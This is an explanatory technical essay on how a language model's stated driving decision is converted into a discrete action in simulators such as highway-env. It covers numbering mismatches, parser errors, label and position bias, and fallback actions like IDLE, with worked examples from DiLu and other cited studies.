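# From a language model's decision to a simulator's action: how the mapping can change the decision

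## What lies between a model's decision and the simulator's action?

Large language models can drive simulated cars. Software describes the traffic to the model in text, the model reasons about the scene and chooses a manoeuvre, and a simulator moves the car. Researchers build such systems to test whether a language model's general knowledge helps with driving. The simulator accepts only one action from a short fixed list, often as a number, so something has to convert the model's sentence into one of the listed actions.

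This conversion can fail even when the model and the simulator both work correctly. Suppose a model correctly reasons that it should move left because the car ahead is slow and the left lane is clear, but the simulator receives the number for "keep lane and speed". The car stays behind the slow one, and no error message appears because the action is legal. Someone watching only the car would conclude that the model drives timidly. Driving models that output a planned path instead of a number show a similar gap between what they state and what they do. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that one of them, Alpamayo-1.5, followed its own stated direction (left or right) in only 71 of 155 scenes.

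### One decision, stage by stage

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that connects GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to highway-env, an open-source simulator of motorway traffic. Once per simulated second, the model chooses one of five actions (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lane to the left, change lane to the right). A run succeeds if the car goes 30 seconds without a collision. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer systems still use the same five actions. The driving agent in *Jev with Foresight* (November 2026) chooses among them every half second, and *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) puts a much more elaborate planner on top of them.

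Wen and colleagues print several of DiLu's decisions with their reasoning. In the one below, the car moves to the right lane instead of the left, but the stages are the same.

The process starts with the simulator's state, a set of numbers. The model's car is 528.53 m along the road and travelling at 16.02 m/s. Car 368 is ahead in the same lane at 558.08 m, going slightly faster, and car 568 is in the lane to the right at 541.40 m, travelling at 21.90 m/s. A program called the scenario descriptor turns these numbers into sentences with a standard structure. The sentences give positions, speeds and accelerations, but not what other drivers intend or where the danger is. The prompt adds instructions, a list of the available actions, a goal (by default, to drive safely and avoid collisions) and a few worked examples from DiLu's memory of past drives.

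The model receives all this as text and reasons step by step in writing, as the prompt instructs. It computes the gap to car 368 as 29.55 m, rules out accelerating, and finds that it could safely keep its speed. It then checks the right lane and finds that safe too. It decides to change lanes, which is "Turn-right" in DiLu's vocabulary. The model's *intention* is the action it states it has decided to take, in this case "Turn-right".

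The simulator cannot use "Turn-right", so the prompt also requires the reply to end with an *action ID*, the number that stands for an action in the interface. The ID must be an integer "without any action name or explanation". The prompt gives one example, in which a decision to decelerate should be written as 4. For the lane change to the right, the model should write 2. Code called a *parser* (Wen and colleagues call theirs a decision decoder) then extracts the action from the model's text and passes it to highway-env.

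There, the number is converted back into the name of a *discrete action*, one of the fixed list of actions that the simulator accepts. The numbering below comes from the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the highway-env manual, and the effects come from the Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*.

| Action ID | Discrete action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | LANE_LEFT | moves the target lane one lane to the left |
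| 1 | IDLE | leaves target lane and target speed as they are |
| 2 | LANE_RIGHT | moves the target lane one lane to the right |
| 3 | FASTER | raises the target speed by one step (default steps: 20, 25 and 30 m/s) |
| 4 | SLOWER | lowers the target speed by one step |

None of the five touches the steering wheel or the throttle directly. Each sets or keeps a target, and a *low-level controller*, the part of the simulator that turns a discrete action into steering and acceleration, works towards it. The Farama Foundation's *Control* gives the formulas. For speed the rule is

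$$a = K_p (v_r - v),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_r$ the target speed and $K_p$ a constant, set in the code to 1/0.6 per second. A car at 25 m/s with a new target of 30 m/s starts with an acceleration of about 8.3 m/s² and eases off as the difference shrinks.

Steering works on the same principle with more steps. The controller measures how far the car is from the centre of its target lane and multiplies that distance by another constant, also 1/0.6 per second, to get a desired sideways speed. For a car doing 16 m/s and 4 m away from the new centre line, this comes to 6.7 m/s. To move sideways that fast, the car has to point arcsin(6.7/16), or about 25 degrees, away from the direction of the lane. The controller converts this heading into a front-wheel angle and repeats the calculation at every simulation step, by default fifteen times a second. One second later, the descriptor produces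 a new text from the new state.

The controller's code contains no instruction for IDLE, so the controller continues with the target lane and target speed it already had. A car that has settled in its lane therefore keeps its lane and speed, which is also how *Jev with Foresight* defines the action, but a car halfway through a lane change finishes the change.

### The grounding step and the mapping error

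The *grounding step* is everything that turns the stated intention into a discrete action. Write $i$ for the intention, $s$ for the state of the traffic and $A$ for the list of discrete actions. The grounding step is then a function

$$g(i, s) = a, \quad a \in A.$$

In DiLu, the model and the parser each perform part of this function. After deciding on "Turn-right", the model writes a 2, which the parser then reads. A programmer can inspect the parser line by line, but the step from "Turn-right" to 2 happens inside the network and leaves no trace except the digit.

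The function needs the state $s$ because the same words can require different actions. Suppose a model's stated intention is to move into the left lane. Before the lane change begins, the right action is LANE_LEFT. Halfway through the change, the right action is IDLE. A second LANE_LEFT would move the target one lane further, if that lane is within reach, because highway-env counts from the lane the car is heading for, not the lane it is in. The car's position on the road also matters, since highway-env treats a lane change off the edge of the road as IDLE.

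Let $a^*$ be the discrete action that the intention calls for in state $s$. A *mapping error* occurs when $g(i, s) \neq a^*$. It is a *silent substitution* if a valid action then runs and nothing reports a fault.

Highway-env can easily run the wrong action without raising an error. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action*, the code converts its input to an integer and looks up the action name stored under that number in a table. A 7 has no entry, so the program raises an error. But if the model meant 0 and the code receives 1, the car idles. The digits 0 to 4 are all valid and the lookup has no access to the model's reasoning, so any slip within that range produces a working command.

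The digits also have no meaning of their own. If a researcher switches off lane changes in highway-env, the list shrinks to three actions, and 0 becomes SLOWER, 1 stays IDLE and 2 becomes FASTER. The text of *Action and Policy*, a manual page for another driving simulator, MetaDrive, gives 0 as a lane change to the left, but the example program further down the page labels 0 "right lane changing".

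### Faults that look the same from outside

When a car does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the mapping or in an earlier or later stage. DiLu's printed cases include two faults from earlier stages.

The lane change described above involved a misread scene. The descriptor supplied correct positions, and the model correctly computed the gap to car 368 as 29.55 m, but its output then described the gap as larger than the preferred following distance of 30 m. The decision rested partly on this error, which is separate from whether the grounding step then delivered a 2.

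In another case the decision itself was bad. The car was at 480.91 m and car 408, in the lane to the right, was at 481.25 m, which is 0.34 m ahead and practically alongside. The model called this distance appropriate and decided to change lanes to the right. The grounding step carried out the decision correctly, and the car hit car 408. If the grounding step had wrongly mapped "Turn-right" to IDLE, the car would have stayed behind a vehicle some 51 m ahead, closing on it at 1.15 m/s, with plenty of time for a better decision. The number of collisions is therefore a poor measure of how often the grounding step fails, since some substitutions do harm, some have no effect and occasionally one prevents a collision that the model's decision would have caused.

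Control can also go wrong after the right action has been chosen. A badly tuned constant in the steering formula would make a car weave or drift on its way into the correct lane. This is not a mapping error, because the simulator executed LANE_LEFT as the model chose. Nor is it a mapping error when the right action arrives too late. DiLu takes 5 to 10 seconds to make a decision meant to cover one second of driving, which does no harm in a simulator that waits for the answer. Qiu and Schotten built their planner for traffic that keeps moving in the meantime. By the time a correctly mapped action runs there, the scene may no longer resemble the one the model reasoned about.

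An observer can tell these faults apart only if the system records the model's intention, and many systems do not. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, in highway-env with the same five actions and IDs. Their prompt gives the model the car's speed and, for each of three lanes, the time to collision (how long until the car would hit something in that lane). It lists the actions as "0 = Turn Left", "1 = Idle" and so on, and asks for only the number.

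In one test scene, the time to collision was 1 second in the left and centre lanes and 4 seconds in the right lane. The prompt's guidelines favour a lane change in such a situation, but both models chose SLOWER. In another scene, with 6 clear seconds ahead, a human would most likely have sped up, but both models chose IDLE. Across 100 runs on each of three road layouts, neither model averaged more than 0.06 lane changes per run.

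Anvar and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards caution, and they are probably right, because stray digits would be spread across all five actions and these choices are not. But the prompt asked for no reasoning, so there is no stated intention to compare with the number, and the record would look the same if a model had decided on "turn right" and then written 4.

### Why designers keep the list short

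A list of manoeuvres suits a language model better than continuous commands, which set the throttle and steering angle directly. Highway-env also accepts continuous commands, and MetaDrive uses them by default, but a language model would have to correct the steering many times a second, and DiLu needs several seconds for one answer. With a list, the model has to decide only whether to overtake, and the controller does the steering. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the five highway-env actions because they keep the decision at the level of overtaking, merging and following distance, and leave out detailed vehicle dynamics.

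Dividing the continuous controls into steps does not give the same benefit, because the actions still describe what the wheel and pedals do. MetaDrive offers this option, with five levels of steering and five of throttle by default, for a total of 25 actions. Its lane-change mode comes closer to highway-env, because it reduces the steering part to left, keep and right and lets a controller set the wheel angle.

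A short list of actions is also easier to learn and to test. Wen and colleagues could compare DiLu with GRAD, a driving program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), because both chose from equivalent sets of five actions. Anvar and colleagues could compare the models' choices with the action a person would most likely pick, which is hard to do with a precise steering angle such as 3.2 degrees.

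Longer or richer lists also cause problems. *DriveMA* (2026) compares driving models that name a single manoeuvre before planning a path with those that name a sequence. Sequences describe the coming motion in more detail, but they enlarge the set of possible decisions, and an early mistake spreads to later steps. Naming a single manoeuvre gave the best balance between what the model could express and how reliably it predicted the right decision.

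Another advantage is speed. The agent in *Jev with Foresight* assigns a probability to each predefined option instead of writing an answer. This takes about 0.13 seconds and leaves no text to parse.

A short list of actions leaves out some sensible decisions. Highway-env takes one action per decision, so no number stands for moving left and slowing down at the same time. A model can easily write that decision in a sentence, and it may well be the best response to the traffic. But no single $a^*$ exists for it, so whichever digit the model writes, half of the decision is lost before the car moves.

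## How can "turn left" come out as "idle"?

Several unrelated faults can turn a decision to move left into IDLE, some in human-written code or prompts and some inside the model.

### Counting from one

Highway-env numbers its five actions from 0 to 4, as programmers usually do, but most other people number lists from 1. If a prompt writer numbers the actions from 1 to 5, or a model answers with an action's position in the list, counting from 1, instead of its ID, every number will be one too high. The table works through this constructed case.

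| Intention | Correct ID | ID sent | What highway-env does |
|---|---|---|---|
| change to the left lane | 0 | 1 | runs IDLE |
| keep lane and speed | 1 | 2 | runs LANE_RIGHT |
| change to the right lane | 2 | 3 | runs FASTER |
| speed up | 3 | 4 | runs SLOWER |
| slow down | 4 | 5 | raises an error, because no action has this number |

Four of the five errors produce no error message. The fifth stops the program when the model decides to slow down. If the model makes that decision one time in twenty, the first error message appears on average at the twentieth decision, after the other substitutions have already changed the car's movement.

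If a model kept deciding to stay in its lane, the car would move right one lane at a time until it reached the rightmost lane. Each further LANE_RIGHT would then count as IDLE, so the car would stay in its lane as the model intended, and someone who watched only the end of the run would see nothing wrong.

The same slip is more dangerous at a junction. According to the Farama Foundation's manual, the agent in highway-env's intersection task controls only speed by default, so the simulator uses its three-item list (SLOWER, IDLE, FASTER). Counting from one turns "slow down" into IDLE and "keep speed" into FASTER. Only "speed up" raises an error, so decisions to brake are lost without a message.

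The fault is harder to notice in a longer list, because only the last item shifts past the end. In MetaDrive's list of 25 steering and throttle combinations, the other 24 would shift to a valid neighbour.

### Two tables for the same road

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, a system in which a vision-language model picks out a game's important features and a decision tree learns to play using them. The prompt for highway driving, one of its three games, lists five actions much like highway-env's, but in a different order, and names the lanes by their position on the screen. SMARTS, another driving simulator, has a third numbering for lane changes.

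| Number | highway-env | iTRACE prompt | SMARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | | | right lane |
| 0 | LANE_LEFT | IDLE | keep lane |
| 1 | IDLE | FASTER | left lane |
| 2 | LANE_RIGHT | SLOWER | |
| 3 | FASTER | SWITCH_UPPER | |
| 4 | SLOWER | SWITCH_LOWER | |

Suppose a model uses highway-env's numbers and the software looks them up in the iTRACE table. The model's 0 for "left" becomes IDLE, its 1 for "idle" becomes FASTER, and its 4 for "slow down" becomes a lane change. All five numbers are valid in both tables but none has the same meaning in both, so every decision produces the wrong action without an error. This case is hypothetical, and the iTRACE prompt may well have matched the simulator its designers used. But both tables are real, and anyone who copies a prompt from one project and a simulator setup from another can create the same mismatch. A model that follows the SMARTS table in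 highway-env also idles when it chooses to go left, because it sends a 1.

Conflicting tables hardly matter to a program that learns by trial and error, because it finds out what 0 does by sending 0 and observing the result, without needing the word "left". A language model depends on the table in its prompt. Its training data may also have included other tables, and highway-env's code is public, so the model could use the default numbering even when the prompt defines a different one.

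A test on movie reviews suggests that such habits persist in recent models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated 200 reviews with a single digit from 1 to 5. In the first run, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive". The second run reversed the numbers, both in the instructions and in the 25 worked examples. The researchers then translated the digits back into words and compared the ratings. A model that simply followed the table would have given the same ratings in both runs.

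Every model changed some of its ratings when the numbers were reversed. GPT-5.4 changed 8.5%, and the two least stable models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, changed 19.5%. Random variation explains some of these changes for some models. With random sampling on, only six of the ten models changed significantly more ratings when the numbers were reversed than when the same prompt was repeated. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed a rating when the prompt was repeated, and changed 10.5% when the numbers were reversed.

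These rates probably overstate the risk for action IDs. On most rating scales 5 is the good end, and that convention is much stronger than any simulator's numbering. Some of the changed ratings must also come from borderline reviews where "negative" and "neutral" both fit, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The results still matter for driving because they show that a clear table in the prompt, with 25 examples of its use, did not fully determine what a digit meant.

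### The wrong digit from the right sentence

The parser can also pick out the wrong number even when the model writes the correct one. In a constructed example, the model replies "lane 1 is clear, turn left: 0". A parser that takes the first digit reads 1, so the car idles. A parser that takes the last digit reads this reply correctly but misreads "0, because lane 1 is clear" as 1.

Traffic descriptions contain many small numbers. Before giving its choice, a model might repeat a time to collision from Anvar and colleagues' prompt, as in "4.0 s on the left, so 0". A parser that takes the first digit would then return 4, and the car would slow down instead of carrying out action 0.

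Lane numbers are especially easy to confuse with action IDs because both are part of the same decision. In the Farama Foundation's code, LANE_LEFT means the neighbouring lane with the lower number, so a car in lane 2 that moves left arrives in lane 1. If the model answers with the target lane's number instead of the action ID, it writes 1, and the simulator executes IDLE. From lane 3 it would write 2, and the car would move right. From lane 1 it would write 0, which happens to be the correct ID, so a programmer who tested only that case would miss the error.

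The minus sign in SMARTS can also cause an error. A parser that searches only for digits turns -1, the right lane, into 1, the left lane.

Prompts like DiLu's try to prevent all this by asking for a bare integer, but small models do not always comply. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes this problem in MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on exam questions. The prompt told the model to answer with one letter, but early versions wrote a paragraph that contained the right answer in words. A parser that looks for a single letter or digit in such a paragraph may find one unrelated to the answer. The developers added training data in which the model sees a few labelled options and only has to name the label of one of them.

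A system that scores the options directly, like the agent in *Jev with Foresight*, doesn't need a parser. But the most probable label is not always the answer the model would have written. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of label scoring and written answers in multiple-choice tests. Where the two disagreed, the written answer changed less when the researchers reordered the options.

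### The right name with the wrong number

A model can also attach the wrong number to the right name. *MemCtrl* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) reports an example from EmbodiedBench, a set of household tasks in simulators, where the model writes a plan as a list of action IDs with their names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, wrote a plan whose first entry was 51, "pick up the hammer". That action was available, but its ID was 28. EmbodiedBench's software looks up the ID, so it could not decode the plan.

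The prompt had already told the model to make sure that the ID matched the name. Dorbala and Manocha then changed the software to look up the name instead, and report a significant increase in valid actions, especially for Qwen. They give no separate figure for this change. Their main results are for the paper's subject, a module that decides what the model should remember. With that module, Qwen's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 14.3% to between 21.4% and 22.8%. The 14.3% appears to be the benchmark's published score, obtained with the original lookup by ID, so part of the rise may come from the new lookup rather than from better memory.

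Both models in the study were small (7 and 12 billion parameters), and Dorbala and Manocha chose them because they did badly on the benchmark. The study also used a list with an entry numbered 51, which is much longer than highway-env's list of five actions. The finding therefore shows that the error occurs, but not how often a current large model would make it with only five actions.

Dorbala and Manocha suspect that the cause is the same as in multiple-choice tests, where a model has to find the right answer and then name its letter. The two tasks have the same structure, since the action name corresponds to the answer and the ID to the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when each step happens inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read particular facts from a model's internal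 values while it processed a question with four options.

Right after the last option, a probe could identify which option the model had chosen. To find out whether the network had stored the option or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place. At the same point, the probe could still identify the chosen option but not its new letter, which became readable only just before the model wrote its answer. Copying internal values from one run into another supported this. Doing so at the end of the options had almost no effect on the letter the model wrote, but doing so at the last position before the answer had a large effect.

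In these two models, choosing an option and finding its label are separate steps, and the second comes late. If only the second step fails, the model makes the right decision but writes the wrong number, as Qwen did with the hammer. Wong and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they warn that a model may work differently when it explains itself before answering. A model like DiLu's has already written "Turn-right" when it needs the digit, so it can use that text, which may make the second step easier.

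Earlier research cited by Wong and colleagues suggests that models first find the answer's position in the list and then look up the label at that position. If the lookup fails and the model outputs the position instead, it gives 1 rather than 0 for the first action. This could be how the counting error in the first table arises inside the network, but that is still a conjecture.

Models that work from camera images have an additional binding problem because they must track which property belongs to which object. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that such models do this with internal position markers, and traced mix-ups between objects directly to failures of these markers.

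### A preference for certain labels or places

Language models also favour some answer letters regardless of the options' content. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, quotes figures for two older models on 1,000 balanced questions, where a model with no letter preference would choose each letter about a quarter of the time. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C, at 32.3%.

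Researchers disagree about whether the letter or the place in the list causes this. If the place does, replacing letters with digits in an action list won't help. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested recent models on questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, showing them the four answers but not the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last answer 45% of the time and the first about 8%, while GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly. Ovcharov then labelled the answers with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or the digits 1 to 4. Sonnet chose the first answer between 9.0% and 9.8% of the time whichever labels were used. How often it chose the last answer did depend on the labels, and was lowest with digits (31%, against 41.5% with Latin letters). The place therefore seems to matter more than the label, at least when the model has little other information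 to use.

The effect is smaller when the question is visible. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each exam question through all four positions and compared a model's best and worst accuracy. The results below are for English questions without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first |
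|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Models trained to reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. This favours designs like DiLu's, where the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a number, over prompting for the number alone. Language also matters, since GPT-5.2's gap grew to 20.8 points on Chinese questions even with reasoning.

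Worked examples in the prompt can widen the gap, which rose to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B with five examples and no reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that some letters may be the correct answer more often than others in such examples. DiLu's prompt includes a few past drives as examples, and on a quiet motorway many of these could end in the number for IDLE. Whether this makes the model more likely to answer IDLE is untested, but it would be easy to check.

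The preference has most influence when the model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 test of four models in which the effect was detectable only when a model answered roughly 60 to 95% of questions correctly. Above that range, too few doubtful cases remain for the order to have a detectable effect. Many driving decisions are doubtful, such as whether to overtake a car that is only slightly slower.

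*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) comes close to this situation, with five options per decision and often no obviously correct one. It shuffled the options for every run. Over 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose each position between 18.8% and 22.1% of the time, where an even spread would be 20%. The deviation is statistically clear but small in practice. Position can matter far more for models that answer questions about images. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), LLaVA models always did best when the correct answer to a spatial question came first, and their accuracy with the correct answer in the worst position was between 33% and 67% of their accuracy with it in the best. For the Qwen models, it was at least 85%.

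Such a preference counts as a mapping error only if the model has already decided. If it writes "turn left" and then writes 1 because it prefers the second place, the grounding step has failed. If it writes only the number, the preference has shaped the decision itself, and no one can separate the two.

The timid driving that Anvar and colleagues observed may therefore have reflected a preference for certain places in the list, since their prompt always gave the actions in the same order. A partial check is possible for one of their models, Gemma 3 12B, which Ovcharov also tested. In his test, it chose the third answer 40% of the time when it could not see the question. The third action in the driving prompt was "Turn Right", yet Gemma made no lane changes in 300 runs. A preference for the third place cannot explain its driving, so caution remains the better explanation. The comparison is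 rough, because the exam had four options and the driving prompt had five.

### Which left?

"Turn left" can mean more than one thing, even with a correct table and a careful parser. At a junction, it means turning onto another road. On a motorway, DiLu's "Turn-right" and the "Turn Left" in Anvar and colleagues' prompt mean changing lanes, after which the car points in the same direction as before.

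Suppose someone reuses that motorway prompt for highway-env's intersection task. The model decides to turn left and writes 0, following the prompt. The simulator is using its speed-only list, so the car slows down. For "turn right" the model writes 2, and the car speeds up. Neither turn is an available action, because a steering controller automatically follows a planned lane.

The meaning of "left" also depends on the point of view. The games in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* cover three cases. In BabyAI, a small grid world, the agent always faces the top of the screen, so its left is also the viewer's left. In the Atari game Skiing, the skier heads for the bottom of the screen, so the skier's left is the viewer's right. In the highway game, the cars drive from left to right, so a driver's left is toward the top of the screen,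 and the left of the screen shows the road behind.

In the highway picture, the cars drive from left to right, so if a model writes "there is free space to the right", the phrase may refer to the road ahead. The correct action would then be FASTER, but a mapping that uses only the word "right" would choose LANE_RIGHT. Names such as SWITCH_UPPER avoid this problem only while the view stays the same, because if the cars drove from right to left, the upper lane would be on the driver's right.

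Near junctions, the ambiguity can also make a correct action look like an error. A model that writes "turn left" 200 m before a junction may be describing the car's route. In that case, if the car is already in the left lane, the correct action for the next second is IDLE.

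## What happens to a command that cannot be carried out?

A model might end its reply with "let the blue car pass, then go left" when the prompt required a number, so the parser cannot find an action in it. The model can also write 0, the correct code for "left", when the car is already in the leftmost lane, and the simulator cannot carry out the command because there is no lane further left. In both cases, what the car does in the next second depends on rules that a programmer wrote in advance.

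### Replies with no usable action

Highway-env stops with an error when it receives a number outside its list. To keep this from ending a long experiment, researchers often add code that handles unusable replies before they reach the simulator. Papers do not always describe this code. Wen and colleagues require DiLu's replies to end in a single integer, but in describing the decision decoder they do not say what happens when a reply lacks one. Such details affect how a reader should interpret the results, because the vehicle moves the same way whether the model chose IDLE or the software filled it in.

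A *fallback action* is the action the software runs when it cannot use the model's output. The simplest kind is the same action every time. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a simulated game in which the code tries up to ten times to get a readable choice from a model. If every attempt fails, one of its fallbacks is to record the choice "GREEN" and put an error message where the model's reasoning would normally go. GREEN is also a valid choice in the game, so anyone who looks only at the choices will count these failures as real decisions. The model in the main experiments never triggered this rule, but a weaker model could.

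Other systems choose the fallback to suit the situation. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to advise on traffic lights. A smaller neural network proposes an action first, and the system uses that action whenever the language model's reply does not fit the required format.

Qiu and Schotten do something similar for highway-env. Their model's reply contains an action, the conditions under which it stays valid (for example, a gap of at least 12 m ahead) and a fallback action. If a field has the wrong type or the software cannot read a condition, the software discards the whole reply. It then runs the action that scores highest under a fixed formula. The safety part of the score is

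$$q = \max\left(0,\; w_T \min\left(\tfrac{T}{5}, 1\right) + w_g \min\left(\tfrac{d}{35}, 1\right) - w_r r\right),$$

where $T$ is the shortest predicted time to collision in seconds, $d$ the gap ahead in metres, $r$ an estimate of collision risk between 0 and 1, and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. An action earns no extra credit for more than 5 seconds or 35 metres. The full score also takes efficiency, comfort and uncertainty into account.

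The car drives much better with a fallback of this kind than with a fixed one. The new problem is that it can keep driving sensibly while the language model contributes nothing, so Qiu and Schotten record each unusable reply as a "parser-fallback" event.

### Repairing the reply

The software can have a model rewrite the reply in the right format instead of replacing the decision. In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the prompts and code around a model that carries out EmbodiedBench's navigation and manipulation tasks. When a reply does not fit the format, the software uses a repair prompt to request the smallest change that would make it fit. The researchers also let a model revise the prompts and code based on what went wrong in earlier runs. In one example in the paper, this process added a list of common faults to the repair prompt, including conversational text around the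 answer, a missing action ID and an ID that is not on the list.

Removing conversational text doesn't change the decision, but replacing an invalid ID may. In Dorbala and Manocha's hammer example, a repair based on the name would give the correct ID, 28. Any other valid number would also satisfy the format, but the robot would then do something the model never chose, and the error would no longer be visible. The format in *EMHO* requires a name beside every ID, so the repairing model usually has the information it needs to avoid this.

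### Asking again

Many programs prompt the model again when its command cannot be carried out. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested models that find their way through buildings by following written instructions. At each step the model receives photographs with numbered markers for the places it can go next, and has to name one marker. The parser reads the number in the field labelled "Action", or a direction such as "Left" if there is no number, and then checks whether the move is possible from the current position. If the move is impossible, the program raises an exception and prompts the model again with an error message. It also sends a reply without a valid action field back to the model for correction.

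This check stops impossible moves, but a wrong move can pass it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, three markers lie to the left and none to the right. The answer "Right" would therefore trigger a new prompt. "Left" would fit three places, and the paper does not explain how the parser chooses among them.

Of 200 runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 148 failed. They attribute 17 of these failures to faulty model output, so prompting the model again did not fix every run. In the other 131, the model produced usable moves but went the wrong way, and in 106 of those it went in circles.

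How often a program can ask the model again depends on whether the simulation pauses for the answer. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes up to 60 attempts to get a readable action, then stops with an error. The game does not change between attempts. The driving system DiLu needs 5 to 10 seconds for each answer, so a car moving at 25 m/s would travel at least another 125 m during one retry if the traffic kept moving.

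*GPTNT* (2026), which tests models that cooperate in a real-time bomb-defusal game, allows no retries. A reply can fail because the software cannot extract a single action from it, or because it is well-formed but names something impossible, such as a label that is not on the screen. The software distinguishes the two failures, but either one ends the turn, and the model receives feedback at the start of its next turn.

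When the feedback contained a request such as "produce a valid action", models tended to repeat the old action, although the game had moved on. Even a gentle reminder to check the output had this effect. The designers therefore made the feedback describe only what had gone wrong on the previous turn.

### Saying that nothing ran

The navigation code that Lee and colleagues print handles an invalid action differently. It returns -1 with an empty plan and a message that "the previous action was not executed", followed by the valid actions and an instruction to choose a different one. That instruction is risky by the standard of *GPTNT*, but it probably does less harm here because the furniture stays in place between turns and the message includes an explicit request for a different action.

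Code that uses -1 to mean "no action" needs care when reused. In SMARTS, -1 is the command for a lane change to the right, so the car would change lanes. In highway-env, -1 would raise an error.

Unlike a household robot, which can stand still, a moving car continues with its old speed and steering targets if the software sends no new command. An accurate message to a driving model would therefore have to describe what the car did, for example "your reply contained no action, and the car kept its lane and speed for one second".

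### When highway-env ignores a valid command

A command can also fail when its number is correct. According to the Farama Foundation's manual, some of highway-env's actions are unavailable at certain moments, and choosing one of them has the same effect as choosing IDLE. The function `get_available_actions` returns the current list, which always includes IDLE. The list includes a lane change only if there is a lane within reach on that side, FASTER only if the target speed is below the maximum, and SLOWER only if the target speed is above the minimum.

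This function only helps if a program calls it. Qiu and Schotten build their options only from the actions that are feasible at that moment. Wen and colleagues write that DiLu's prompt lists all five actions. A model in the leftmost lane can therefore decide on "Turn-left" and correctly write 0, after which the simulator runs IDLE. The grounding step correctly maps the decision to LANE_LEFT, and the simulator changes it one stage later. A log of the numbers sent to the simulator would therefore show a lane change that never took place. DiLu's prompt also includes the model's previous decisions, so the next prompt would include the decision to turn left and show the car in the same lane, with no explanation.

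An ignored SLOWER can be more dangerous than an ignored lane change. With the default settings, the lowest target speed is 20 m/s. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, 25 m behind another car doing 15 m/s. The gap will close in 5 seconds. Even if the model chooses SLOWER at every step, the car will not brake, because its target speed is already at the minimum. Only a lane change can prevent the collision.

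The list of available actions depends on the road and the target speed, but not on other traffic. So a lane change into a space that another car occupies stays on the list, and highway-env will carry it out. DiLu's collision with car 408 began with such a command.

During a lane change, the list can also offer a command that will have no effect, because highway-env builds the list from the lane the car is in but applies a lane-change command relative to the lane the car is heading for. For example, when a car is moving from lane 1 to lane 0, the leftmost lane, the list still offers LANE_LEFT until the car is closer to lane 0 than to lane 1, even though there is no lane further left.

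Now suppose a fast car comes up in lane 0 and the model decides to stay in lane 1 after all. "Stay in the lane" sounds like IDLE, but IDLE would let the lane change finish. The correct command is LANE_RIGHT, which moves the target back to lane 1. The lane change also continues if the model's reply is unreadable and the software falls back on IDLE.

### Why idling is a tempting fallback

IDLE is the obvious fallback in highway-env. It is always available, it starts no new manoeuvre, and the simulator already treats unavailable commands as IDLE. Idling also rarely looks like a malfunction. Anvar and colleagues' models mostly idled or slowed down, and still completed 72 to 94% of their runs.

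Keeping the lane is also a common response when two decision-making systems disagree. *HighwayLLM* (2024) combines a language model with a driving program trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the car carried out an action only if both had chosen it independently, and otherwise kept its lane. This was meant to avoid the risks of lane changes and overtaking. But if one chose to brake and the other to change lanes, the rule would keep the car in its lane even though neither had chosen to carry on as before.

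A good argument for cautious fallbacks in general is that they leave time to correct a mistake. In a driving test described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra braked and waited when something blocked the car's way. Waiting helped because the model used the time to revise its estimate of how the other traffic was moving. It then chose a way around the obstacle and finished the route without a collision.

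IDLE does not provide that time if the car is closing on something. In highway-env it keeps the target speed unchanged, and the speed formula does not depend on the car ahead. A car doing 25 m/s, 20 m behind one doing 20 m/s, will hit it after 4 seconds. At DiLu's rate of one decision per second, four unreadable replies in a row would cause the collision. Idling is just as unsuitable where the lane is about to end.

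Replacing a command with SLOWER can be unsafe. Lowering the target speed from 25 to 20 m/s makes the controller initially brake at about 8.3 m/s², which is emergency braking, and a car close behind may not be able to react in time.

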